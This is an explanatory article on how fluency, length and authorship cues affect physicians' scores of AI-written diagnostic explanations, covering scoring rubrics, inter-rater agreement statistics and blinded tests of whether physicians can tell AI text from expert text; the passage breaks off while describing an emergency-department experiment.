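# How fluency, length and authorship affect physicians' ratings of AI diagnostic explanations

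## What do physicians score when they grade an AI's diagnostic explanation?

A diagnostic explanation is the written argument for a diagnosis. It summarises the patient, gives a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of possible conditions), and lists the findings for and against each condition. Physicians write these explanations in hospital notes, and medical educators grade trainees' explanations using rubrics, or scoring guides. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write similar explanations from a description of a patient. Many researchers who evaluated the models checked only whether the right diagnosis appeared on the list, or how high it ranked. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* that researchers have more recently used the educators' rubrics to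 judge the models' reasoning as well.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Physicians gave it a perfect mark on a 10-point reasoning rubric for 78 of its 80 responses. On the same set of cases, attending physicians, who have finished their training, had earned a perfect mark for 28 of 80 responses, and residents, who are still in training, for 16 of 72. Physicians who score an explanation read the clinical reasoning and the writing together, so a model could gain marks for either.

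### Inference and presentation

Take an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who comes to the emergency department ten days after bowel surgery. She became breathless this morning and has a sharp pain in the right side of her chest when she breathes in. Her left calf is swollen. Her oxygen saturation is 91%, which is low; her pulse is 92, her blood pressure is normal and her chest X-ray is clear. She has no cough or fever. A diagnostic explanation might read:

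> A 58-year-old woman, ten days after bowel surgery, has had sudden breathlessness and pleuritic chest pain since this morning. The most likely diagnosis is **pulmonary embolism**. Her recent surgery and swollen calf make a clot likely, and low oxygen with a clear chest X-ray fits a blockage in the arteries of the lung. **Pneumonia** is less likely. It would fit the pain, but she has no cough or fever, and the X-ray is clear.

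The inference is the set of claims about which findings support which diagnosis, and how strongly. Surgery and a swollen calf raise the probability of a clot. The lack of fever and the clear X-ray count against pneumonia. Embolism therefore ranks above pneumonia. The words "most likely" and "less likely" are also part of the inference, because changing them would change the clinical claim.

The presentation is whatever an editor could alter while leaving those claims alone: the headings, the bold type, the full sentences, the length. Such properties are surface features of the text. A physician in a hurry might write instead:

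> 58F, 10 days post bowel surgery, sudden SOB, pleuritic pain. Likely PE: L calf swollen, sats 91%, CXR clear. Doubt pneumonia.

The shorthand keeps most of the inference (SOB is shortness of breath, PE is pulmonary embolism, and CXR is chest X-ray), but it leaves out the reason for doubting pneumonia. The physician may well have considered cough and fever without writing that down, but a rater can't tell.

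In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) use the term "expressed clinical reasoning" for what a rater can see in a response. They treat a score as a judgement about one response to one case. It is not direct evidence of general clinical competence or of how the model arrived at its answer, since a plausible written rationale may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Their rubric puts communication in a separate domain from factual accuracy and the several kinds of reasoning, but they have not yet tested whether raters can keep the domains apart in practice. The line between communication and the other domains is not always clear, and hedging, or wording that marks uncertainty, falls on both sides of it. On their five-point scale for uncertainty, a stock phrase such as "please consult a doctor"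 scores 2, while a response that identifies the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, scores 3 or higher.

### The four usual instruments

**The R-IDEA score** comes from hospital teaching. Schaye, Miller and colleagues published it in 2021, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool for Resident and Fellow Admission Notes*, as a more precisely worded version of an older tool called IDEA. A rater adds up points in four parts:

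| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and precise medical descriptors |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Two points if the writer states it explicitly and ranks it explicitly |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis | 0–2 | One point for one objective finding, two for two or more |
| Explanation of an alternative | 0–2 | The same count, for at least one alternative diagnosis |

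Read literally, these rules give the long explanation above a 10 and the shorthand an 8, because the shorthand links no finding to pneumonia. The rater does not need to know the true diagnosis. Schaye and colleagues built the tool using trainees' admission notes without the rest of the medical chart. They rated whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate, though they expected supervisors to judge both in practice. Suppose a writer put pneumonia first, citing the sharp pain and low oxygen, and embolism second, citing the pulse of 92 and normal blood pressure. That explanation would also earn a 10 under a literal reading of the rubric, though most physicians would think it a poor reading of the case.

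**The Bond score** runs from 0 to 5 and measures only how close a differential diagnosis comes to the true diagnosis, so the rater has to know the true diagnosis. Bond, Schwartz, Weaver and colleagues (2012) devised the original for *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, a test of four diagnostic computer programs on 20 cases. Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025) describe an adapted version in *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*. In this version, a 5 means that the list contains the actual diagnosis, a 4 something very close, a 3 something closely related that might have helped, a 2 something related but unlikely to help, and a 0 nothing close. The score doesn't depend on the explanation or on where the correct diagnosis ranks in the list. For example, GPT-4 placed syphilis tenth on a list of twelve for a patient with neurosyphilis,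 and the list scored 5.

**Item-by-item checklists** are answer keys that experts write for each case, so raters have the accepted answer in front of them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used one in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with physicians, and Brodeur and colleagues reused it for six of their cases. A response gets one point for each acceptable initial diagnosis, up to two each for findings in favour and findings against, one or two for the final diagnosis, and up to two for each of three proposed next steps. Raters convert the total to a percentage. A checklist tests the content more closely than R-IDEA does, because only findings that match the key earn points.

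Likert ratings and pairwise preferences leave the most to the rater's judgement. On a Likert scale, the rater picks a point on an ordered scale. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann, Tu and colleagues (2023) asked raters how appropriate a differential was, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), compared with the list the rater had just drawn up. Other studies tie the scale to a known answer. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases* rated the comprehensiveness of each differential from 1 to 5 and took the final diagnosis in the medical record as its reference. In a pairwise preference, the rater reads two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. Whether the rater knows the true diagnosis depends on what the researchers supply, and "better"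 can mean sounder, clearer, or simply more thorough-looking.

### What the near-perfect R-IDEA score leaves open

The headline result is based on the R-IDEA rubric. The 80 responses came from 20 teaching cases, each with four stages, from the first triage information to the test results. At each stage, o1-preview wrote a problem summary, a ranked differential and a justification.

Counting perfect marks makes the gap look larger than the scores themselves do. Brodeur and colleagues took the physicians' marks from an earlier study by Stephanie Cabral and colleagues, in which 21 attendings and 18 residents worked through selected cases. HealthDay News (2024) gives the median scores from that study as 9 for attendings and 8 for residents, against 10 for GPT-4. The typical attending response was one point short of perfect. (The preprint of the *Science* paper, *Superhuman performance of a large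 language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), has 16 of 80 for the residents in its text, but the 312 scores in its chart leave room for only 72 resident responses.)

In the 252 trainee notes that Schaye and colleagues rated, writers averaged 3.37 out of 4 on the summary but only 0.49 out of 2 on explaining an alternative diagnosis. Schaye and colleagues attributed the low score to trainees spending less time on alternatives, and doubted that explaining them was a fundamentally different skill. The medians don't show whether the attendings lost points there too, but if they did, part of the model's lead comes from writing out what physicians leave unsaid.

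Brodeur and colleagues also used a measure that prose had less room to influence. For the triage stage, they counted how many of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a physician must consider, appeared in each differential. The model's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of attendings or residents. With 18 cases, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, so the result is only a reason to examine the R-IDEA gap more closely.

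### Validity

Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its users want it to measure. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* combines the two frameworks that dominate the assessment of clinical reasoning. Samuel Messick's framework classifies the kinds of evidence that can support a score. Michael Kane's concerns the inferences people make to get from a score to a verdict such as "competent".

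Kane's approach is useful here because readers may draw several inferences at once from the R-IDEA result. The weakest is that a response scoring 10 out of 10 documents its reasoning well. A stronger one is that the reasoning is clinically sound, and a still stronger one is that the system reasons better than physicians. Schaye and colleagues gathered evidence that mostly bears on the weakest inference. They had clinician educators develop the wording, tried it out on other faculty, and found that three raters scored the same notes consistently. They did not collect what Messick called evidence of relations to other variables, which would show whether people with high scores also do well on a separate measure, such as getting the diagnosis right. They acknowledge this. The gap is modest for a tool meant to give trainees feedback on their notes, but serious when researchers use the tool to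 compare a machine's reasoning with a physician's.

Scores lose validity when they are affected by a feature unrelated to the quality being measured. Testing specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance, and the textbook example is a history essay that gains marks for neat handwriting. Collecting more ratings does not fix the problem, because averaging tends to cancel out chance errors but not a preference that all the raters share. Agreement between raters does not rule it out either. The two physicians who scored o1-preview agreed on 79 of 80 responses (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.89), but two people with the same taste in prose would agree just as well.

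### How prose could raise a score

Physicians may score an explanation highly simply because they like how it reads. Fluent writing can make them think better of the content than it deserves, perhaps without their noticing. The effect is presumably strongest on Likert ratings and pairwise preferences, where raters have no list of required findings to check the clinical claims against. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026) that a wrong answer is more dangerous the more fluent it is.

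Prose can also score higher by including more findings that match a checklist. In the invented case, the long explanation scored two points higher than the shorthand because it had an extra sentence of countable findings. A rater indifferent to style would have awarded the same two points. Stricter rubrics should limit the influence of a rater's taste, but they don't prevent this effect and may make it worse, because each item on an additive key gives a longer answer another chance to score.

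Finally, raters can sometimes guess from the style whether a person or a model wrote an explanation. Bold headings, full sentences and an absence of abbreviations suggest a language model, while a terse note such as "Doubt pneumonia" suggests a physician. A rater's opinion of AI may then raise or lower the score, unlike extra matches on a checklist, which can only raise it. Researchers try to prevent this by blinding, which means hiding from raters whether a text came from a person or a model. Blinding would have achieved little in the R-IDEA comparison, because the two raters scored the 80 model responses as a set and the physicians' scores already existed.

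Some effects of prose on ratings are justified. Kotwal (2019) describes high-quality documentation of clinical reasoning as a professional responsibility and essential for patient safety. If the invented patient develops a fever overnight, a physician on the next shift who reads "no cough or fever" can see at once that one of the reasons for ranking pneumonia second no longer holds, while one who reads "Doubt pneumonia" has to reconstruct the argument from the chart. Jiang and colleagues likewise tell raters not to penalise extra explanation when it clarifies uncertainty, safety or the link between findings and decisions. The two additional points for the long version are fair if raters are judging which note a colleague would rather inherit, but much harder to defend if they are judging which writer was better at working out what was wrong with the patient.

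## How closely do physicians agree when they grade the same explanation?

If two physicians would score the same explanation differently, its score depends partly on who grades it. Researchers usually check for this by having at least two physicians grade the same responses separately, then reporting how closely the scores match. Published agreement ranges from near-perfect to no better than chance. This range partly reflects real differences in how physicians judged the responses, but it also depends on which statistic was used and how much the responses varied in quality.

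### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of responses that both raters scored the same. It can make raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of explanations and pick which ones at random. Both will pass 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both will fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on 82% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

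> kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would match by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. In the example it is 0.82. If the two raters then read the explanations and agreed on 91% of them, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, because 0.91 is halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict.

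Plain kappa penalizes a disagreement between 9 and 10 as much as one between 1 and 10. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller gaps less, with a penalty proportional to the gap under linear weights and to its square under quadratic weights. On a five-point scale, the penalty for a one-point gap is a quarter of that for a four-point gap under linear weights, and a sixteenth under quadratic weights. Quadratic weights therefore tend to give higher kappas for the same ratings, as *Automatic evaluation of degree of cleanliness in capsule endoscopy* points out.

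Studies with more than two raters often use Fleiss's kappa, which extends the same correction for chance to a whole panel. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses, as opposed to random error and, in some versions, differences in strictness between raters. Kendall's W measures how similarly several raters rank the same items, from 0 for no common order to 1 for an identical one. (A study from the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, which a later section covers, reported values of 0.39 to 0.67.)

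### Six kappas from one study

In their 2026 *Science* paper, Brodeur and colleagues reported a kappa for each of six grading tasks, with two physicians grading each one.

| What the raters scored | Identical scores | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| R-IDEA score, teaching cases | 79 of 80 | 0.89 |
| Management checklist | not given | 0.71 |
| Bond score, published cases | 120 of 143 | 0.66 |
| Bond score, emergency cases | 496 of 911 | 0.51 |
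| Diagnostic checklist, landmark cases | not given | 0.42 |
| Test plans, published cases | 113 of 130 | 0.26 |

Only the R-IDEA and landmark-case raters graded reasons for a diagnosis. The Bond raters judged lists of diagnoses, and in the emergency experiment each list contained only disease names, five at most. The management checklist covered decisions about what to do next for a patient, and the test plans covered which tests to order.

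The same two people can produce quite different kappas on different tasks, so the table doesn't rank the graders by how careful they were. The preprint by Brodeur and colleagues identifies most of the raters, all of them co-authors. Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman had kappas of 0.66 on the published cases, 0.51 on the emergency cases and 0.42 on the landmark cases. Evelyn Bin Ling and Priyank Jain had kappas of 0.89 on the R-IDEA responses and 0.71 on the management cases.

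The published kappa of 0.51 for the emergency cases is presumably linearly weighted, like the other five that Brodeur and colleagues reported, although the preprint calls it a Cohen's kappa without mentioning weights. The adapted Bond scale has five possible scores, so two raters who used them in similar proportions would match at least 20% of the time by chance. With 54% observed agreement, an unweighted kappa could then be no higher than 0.43. The raters initially gave different scores to nearly half the lists, but some of those differences were harmless. Brodeur and colleagues counted both 4 and 5 as a success, so a disagreement between those two scores would not have changed the result.

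### How 87% agreement became a kappa of 0.26

The raters agreed on 113 of 130 test plans, which is 0.87. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that the two published numbers imply:

> expected agreement = (0.87 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.82

Chance agreement is this high because 87.5% of plans got the same final score, a 2 on a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 2 (nearly identical to what the patient's own doctors did). Another 11% got a 1 and 1.5% got a 0. Two raters who each give a 2 to 90% of plans and a 1 to the rest will agree 82% of the time by chance, as in the pass-or-fail example above. Judging the plans can therefore raise agreement by at most 18 percentage points. The actual raters exceeded chance by a little under 5 points, about a quarter of the possible gain.

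This calculation uses the unweighted formula, but the actual kappa used linear weights. If all 17 disagreements were between neighbouring scores, each would earn half credit, raising observed agreement to 0.93 and the chance agreement needed to produce a kappa of 0.26 to 0.91. The raters still had very little room to do better than chance.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the same effect with real ratings of dogs' eyes. Two examiners judging whether each dog was fit for breeding agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes. They both passed 52 and both failed one, and kappa was 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the examiners both passed 27 eyes and both failed 26. Agreement was still 53 of 60, but kappa rose to 0.77.

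Brodeur and colleagues attribute their low kappa of 0.26 to "severe class imbalance". The arithmetic supports this explanation, but it doesn't make the 87% agreement more trustworthy. In the original dog data, the examiners' agreement was 94% on passes but 22% on failures, so they rarely agreed on which eyes were bad despite the high overall figure. The test plans may have the same problem, but the set contains so few poor plans that neither the 87% nor the 0.26 is good evidence of whether two physicians would recognise the same poor plan.

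### How 0.89 can depend on three responses

The R-IDEA scores were even more lopsided, since 78 of the 80 responses ended up with a perfect 10. Kappa was still high because the two raters agreed about the exceptions, but that agreement covers very few responses.

Here is one set of scores that would produce the published figures. Both raters give 77 responses a 10 and two others an 8. On the last response, one gives a 10 and the other a 9, and a third physician settles on 10. The raters match on 79 of 80 responses, and the linear-weighted kappa is 0.89. If the more generous rater had missed the fault in one of the two weaker responses and given it a 10, the raters would still match on 78 of 80, but kappa would drop to 0.56. If that rater had given every response a 10, perhaps without reading them, the two would match on 77 of 80 and kappa would be zero.

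So the 0.89 is evidence that Ling and Jain noticed the same faults in two or three responses, but not that they could tell a good explanation from a slightly better one, since nearly all the responses were at the top of the scale. The trainee notes that Schaye and colleagues used to develop the rubric were a better test of it, because the trainees usually lost points on the alternative diagnosis.

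### From chance level to near-perfect agreement

Two studies from September 2026 show how widely agreement between physicians can vary. Both examined ratings of medical advice rather than diagnosis, so their figures are only a rough guide to agreement on diagnostic explanations.

In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou (2026) had ten rheumatologists from Greece, Germany and Denmark grade four chatbots' answers to 54 questions about fertility, pregnancy and breastfeeding in women with rheumatic diseases. The rheumatologists rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, safety and completeness. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from −0.043 to 0.059, about the same as if they had assigned their usual mix of scores at random.

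Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız (2026), in *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, recruited two anaesthesiologists to grade four models' advice on 100 invented patients who were taking blood thinners and due for surgery. They assessed the recommendations on whether and when to stop the drug, whether to go ahead with the operation, and which anaesthesia to use, as well as how well the model justified them. The raters' agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, ranged from 0.63 to 0.99.

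Part of this gap comes from how agreement was calculated. In Vossen and colleagues' kappas, a 4 from one rheumatologist and a 5 from another count as complete disagreement, while with quadratic weights they count as almost full agreement. But Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız also report unweighted kappas, which range from 0.39 to 1.00, so most of the gap remains.

Vossen and colleagues' other statistics make agreement look stronger than it was. Their intraclass correlations of 0.26 to 0.69 describe the average of all ten raters, which is more reliable than a single rater's score. Converting their published test statistics gives a reliability of only about 0.03 to 0.18 for a single rheumatologist. They also report Kendall's W values of 0.17 to 0.55 and interpret them as weak to moderate agreement about the answers. But the degrees of freedom in their table show that the calculation ranked the ten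 rheumatologists from strict to lenient, not the 54 answers. A high W here therefore reflects disagreement, because it means that the same people were stricter than the others on question after question.

Agreement in HealthBench, OpenAI's large set of graded health conversations, falls in between. Its physicians decided whether a model's response met a written criterion, such as giving a suitable emergency referral. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians and found that the raters split on 22.5% of cases. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would agree by chance on about 65% of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, assuming two raters for every case, which was true of 94% of them. Physicians also agreed poorly when grading hospital discharge notes, in a study that the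 next section describes.

### What explains the spread

The anaesthesiologists answered narrower questions. Whether to stop a drug before surgery is close to a yes-or-no decision, and they gave identical scores for it in every case. They also worked through five practice cases beforehand. The rheumatologists used a European guideline as their standard, but they had to rate "completeness and relevance" on a numerical scale from "very poor" to "excellent". Vossen and colleagues think that their raters interpreted the criteria and the scale differently, and that the guideline sometimes conflicts with drug labels.

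Precise criteria probably help physicians agree, but HealthBench suggests that they have limits. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between the criteria accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Every response in that dataset came with a written criterion, so the analysis can't show how much worse agreement would be without one.

Agreement also depends on the quality of the responses. In the anaesthesia study, 92.7% of ratings were either a 1 or a 5, which suggests that the raters found most of the advice clearly right or clearly wrong. The models' responses were also repetitive. ChatGPT received the lowest mark for its justification 127 times, and 109 of those marks were for responses containing much the same generic assurance that the patient's blood tests were fine and spinal anaesthesia was safe. Once both raters had decided that this assurance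 was unacceptable, that one judgement could produce dozens of agreements. The kappas therefore reflect fewer separate judgements than the 100 cases suggest.

The rheumatologists were comparing answers of much more similar quality. Average accuracy scores for DeepSeek's 54 answers ranged from 3.8 to 4.7, and Fleiss's kappa was lowest for these ratings. Gemini's average completeness scores varied the most, from 2.3 to 4.6, and had the highest intraclass correlation. Raters can hardly agree on which answers are better when all the answers are about equally good. Physicians in HealthBench also disagreed most often on borderline responses, partly because Borgohain and Mariathas used the physicians' own votes to decide which responses were borderline.

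In HealthBench, physicians disagreed most when the conversation was ambiguous or left out information. They disagreed on 28.0% of those cases, against 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When a panel of physicians had marked the medical question itself as genuinely uncertain, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%. Missing information could easily divide raters of a diagnostic explanation too. If the description of the woman with the swollen calf had not mentioned fever, one rater might assume that she had none, while another might mark the explanation down for failing to ask. Still, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained. Some may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own earlier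 reading only 53% of the time.

Adding raters makes the average score more reliable. For the accuracy of Gemini's answers, for example, reliability rises from about 0.09 with one rheumatologist to 0.50 with ten. But a larger panel is also likely to include people with different grading habits, especially if they come from three countries. Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız, who ran a single-centre study with two raters, warn that the strong agreement they found may not hold across institutions.

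Shared training could plausibly explain that strong agreement, as well as the higher kappas in the *Science* study, where the raters were collaborators. But in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, physicians reached only fair agreement even after training with a pre-tested manual for reviewing medical reports. The rheumatology and anaesthesia studies differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which one matters most.

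### Raters can share a bias

Raters can agree perfectly just because they like the same kind of prose. Suppose two raters grade 100 explanations, half of them fluent and half terse, with good and bad reasoning equally common in both halves. If both raters pass every fluent explanation and fail every terse one, they agree on all 100. Chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 1, but their scores contain no information about the reasoning.

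Real raters are surely less extreme, but measures of agreement would also miss a milder version of the same bias. If polish adds a point to both raters' scores, the gap between them stays the same. Kappa could even go up, because the raters have another reason to score the same responses highly. The intraclass correlation has the same weakness, because it counts any shift shared by all the raters as a true difference between the responses, whether the cause is a missed diagnosis or bold type.

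Borgohain and Mariathas found that the length of a HealthBench response did not significantly predict whether physicians would disagree about it. Length could still influence grading, because if every physician preferred longer answers to the same degree, length would raise the scores without causing disagreement.

Studies of how clinicians judge one another's work suggest that raters may share biases. *Peer review of the quality of care* reports systematic bias related to whether the reviewer was a physician or a nurse practitioner. A panel of only physicians could not have revealed that bias, however well its members agreed. The raters in the AI studies are nearly always physicians, often academics who write and grade case discussions as part of their job, so they may well have similar ideas about what good written reasoning looks like.

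### What discussion hides

When two raters disagree, researchers often have them discuss the case and then analyse a single agreed score. Brodeur and colleagues did this for the published cases and the emergency cases. For the R-IDEA responses and both checklists, a third physician, Brodeur himself, settled the differences. They calculated the kappas from the original scores, so these show the initial disagreement, but the main results use only the settled scores. In the emergency experiment, the raters initially disagreed on 415 of 911 lists. The success rates for the model and the physicians therefore depend partly on how the raters resolved those disagreements, and the error bars don't show how often another pair would have settled on a different score.

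Discussion can correct simple mistakes, such as overlooking a diagnosis near the bottom of a list. It can also lead two people to agree for reasons that have little to do with the response, such as one person's seniority or stubbornness. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, summarise earlier research on peer review of papers and grant applications. In that research, discussion made the members of a group agree more with one another, but it did not bring separate groups closer together and often drove them further apart. Stelmakh and colleagues suspected that reviewers might be following whoever spoke first, but they found no sign of this in a test on 1,544 conference papers, so the cause is still unclear.

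The same thing happened when 13 physicians reviewed hospital records in pairs and rated the quality of care. After discussion, the reliability of their ratings rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 across pairs. Even before discussion, physicians agreed more with their partners than with the other physicians, perhaps because working together had given them common standards.

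Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız kept their two raters' answers separate on the question of whether each would follow the advice in practice. The first anaesthesiologist would have followed DeepSeek's advice in 46% of cases and the second in 59%. ChatGPT did significantly worse than Claude by both raters' answers, but significantly worse than DeepSeek and Qwen only by the second rater's. Having the raters agree on a single set of answers before the analysis would have hidden this difference.

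## Can blinded physicians tell AI text from physician text?

Blinded raters can still guess who wrote a text, so some researchers ask them to guess and compare their accuracy with chance. When half the texts come from a model, a rater who sees no difference should be right about 50% of the time, and one who recognises the model's style should do better. A rater who notices a real difference but links it to the wrong author can do worse than chance. Published tests include all three outcomes.

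### Dr. CaBot and the case conferences

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital since 1923. In each one, an expert works through a difficult case for colleagues, usually without knowing the final diagnosis. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system that writes the same kind of discussion. They named it Dr. CaBot after Richard Cabot, the physician who started the series.

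CaBot runs on a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3 in this experiment. For each new case, the system finds the two most similar past cases and gives the model the experts' discussions of them, with instructions to copy the style. The model then searches about 1.6 million abstracts from medical journals for papers to cite. The prompts discourage bullet points and rule out introductory and concluding sections, which the published discussions don't have. Buckley and colleagues also used physicians' feedback on nine other cases to make the system sound more like an expert. Before the test, they had therefore removed many of the surface features that readers usually use to recognize AI text.

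Two attending physicians and three residents, all in internal medicine, then read pairs of discussions in random order, one by CaBot and one by the journal's expert, and had to say which was which. To keep the comparison fair, Buckley and colleagues excluded cases in which the expert knew the diagnosis, had helped treat the patient, showed figures or tables, or used information that CaBot didn't have. The physicians judged 31 pairs (62 texts) and named the source correctly for 16 texts (26%). They were unsure about one case, which counted as wrong.

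For 22 of the cases (44 texts), the physicians also rated each discussion from 1 to 5 on the overall quality of the differential, the justification for each diagnosis, the citations, and how well it would engage learners. They still did not know the source. CaBot scored higher than the experts on all four scales.

In Buckley and colleagues' study, physicians probably saw a difference between CaBot's discussions and the originals but attributed it the wrong way round. The paper concludes that they "were unable to distinguish" the two, but guessing should have produced about 31 correct answers, and they gave only 16. Leaving out the unsure case, they were wrong 73% of the time, so CaBot's text passed as an expert's more often than the experts' own text did. One physician wrote that CaBot's text had "Human speech patterns, well reasoned, very relevant to history", while the physician-written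 text had "AI speech patterns".

### Counting 62 texts or 31 pairs

The strength of this evidence depends on how many separate judgements the physicians made. Buckley and colleagues count 62 trials, but a rater who attributes one text in a pair to CaBot also attributes the other to the expert, so both answers are right or both are wrong. The 16 correct answers are therefore presumably 8 correct choices out of 31.

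The table shows how likely pure guessing would be to produce a result at least this far from 50%, in either direction.

| What counts as one judgement | Correct | Probability under guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Each text | 16 of 62 | 0.0002 |
| Each pair | 8 of 31 | 0.011 |
| Each pair, without the unsure case | 8 of 30 | 0.016 |
| Each case, in the worst scenario | 8 of 27 | 0.052 |

The published 95% confidence interval for the accuracy, 17% to 38%, treats all 62 answers as independent. Counting the 31 pairs is fairer than counting the 62 texts. The same method applied to 8 of 31 pairs gives a wider interval, 14% to 43%, which is still below 50%.

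Even the 31 pairs are not quite independent, because they came from 27 cases. In four cases, two physicians judged the same pair of texts, and physicians with similar ideas about AI writing would tend to make the same mistake. The last row of the table removes the four repeat judgments, assuming all of them were wrong, and the result becomes borderline.

Each physician judged about six pairs, but this matters less. Suppose a physician always picks the discussion with the longer sentences as the human one. If the two sets of texts were interchangeable, this rule would pick the expert's text about half the time, so the physician would still score about 50%. A consistent rule can produce a score of 26% only if CaBot's texts differ from the experts' in the feature the rule uses.

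The small panel limits how far the result generalizes to other physicians. Even if all five did worse than chance, their agreement could be a coincidence, since five coin tosses all land on the same side one time in 16. The data are reasonably good evidence that these raters saw a difference, but weaker evidence that most physicians would misread it in the same way.

The misattribution also affects how to read the quality ratings. Blinding should keep a rater's beliefs about the author from lining up with the real author. Here they did line up, in reverse, because the physicians took CaBot for the expert in most of the pairs. If they thought better of work that they believed a colleague had written, the mistake would have raised CaBot's scores and lowered the experts'. (Formal blinding indices, which a later section covers, can detect this kind of failure.)

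### Results close to chance

Physicians at practices that refer patients to a Swiss hospital came much closer to 50% in a test with discharge notes. Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, trained an open model, Mixtral 8×7B, on 1,028 to 1,920 of the hospital's German-language notes for each of three kinds of admission: planned chemotherapy, acute coronary syndrome and acute lower back pain. Two senior and two junior physicians each read 60 notes, half of them written by the model, and judged whether AI had written each one.

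The raters identified the author correctly 51.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 45.4% to 57.9%). They labeled 35.0% of the AI notes and 31.7% of the human notes as AI-written, so they answered "human" about two-thirds of the time regardless of the author. They also agreed little with one another about which notes were AI-written, with a Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only 0.09. These results are much closer than the CaBot result to what we would expect if the texts were indistinguishable.

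The model's task was easier than CaBot's. Discharge notes for common admissions follow a fixed pattern, and the model was trained on more than a thousand examples of each kind from the same hospital. The notes also contain little argument about competing diagnoses, so the result may not apply to diagnostic explanations.

Burn and colleagues separately asked nine physicians to grade 150 AI-written notes on nine five-point scales. The physicians agreed poorly despite written instructions, with an alpha of 0.33. The fine-tuned model had the highest median total, 33 out of 45, compared with 28 for the same model given only instructions. Burn and colleagues interpret one of the scales as rewarding a less synthetic tone. A note could therefore lose marks for quality just for sounding machine-written, even though the graders did not know which model or prompt had produced it.

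Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MedCaseAgent*, report a result that is less impressive than it looks. Their system writes case reports about patients with rare diseases from clinical notes and images. They showed five pairs of reports to each of 32 clinicians, all with at least five years' experience of reviewing case reports. Each pair contained an AI report and the published report on the same patient, and the clinicians judged which one a language model had written and which they preferred. Of the 32 clinicians, 26 identified the AI report in no more than three of their five pairs.

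Chu and colleagues acknowledge that someone tossing a coin would have an 81.25% chance of scoring three or fewer out of five. That matches the proportion of clinicians who did so, 26 out of 32. But the threshold is crude, because it groups a clinician who got every pair wrong with one who got three right. The clinicians as a group probably did not misattribute the reports as badly as CaBot's raters did. If every clinician had been right only 26% of the time, fewer than one of the 32 would be expected to get four or five pairs right, and six did.

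People in other professions also tend to do little better than chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of such tests, includes one by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones.

### Blinding by taking the prose away

CaBot's developers made its writing resemble a physician's. Brodeur and colleagues instead removed nearly all of the AI's and the physicians' writing in the emergency department experiment from their *Science* paper.

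The patients came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues drew them at random from two weeks of emergency patients who went on to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them at three points in their care. At triage, the record contained little more than the main complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note. At the second point, it also included the emergency physician's history, examination and reasoning, with laboratory and imaging results. At the third, on admission, it also included the admitting team's assessment. At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians wrote a differential diagnosis from the same information.

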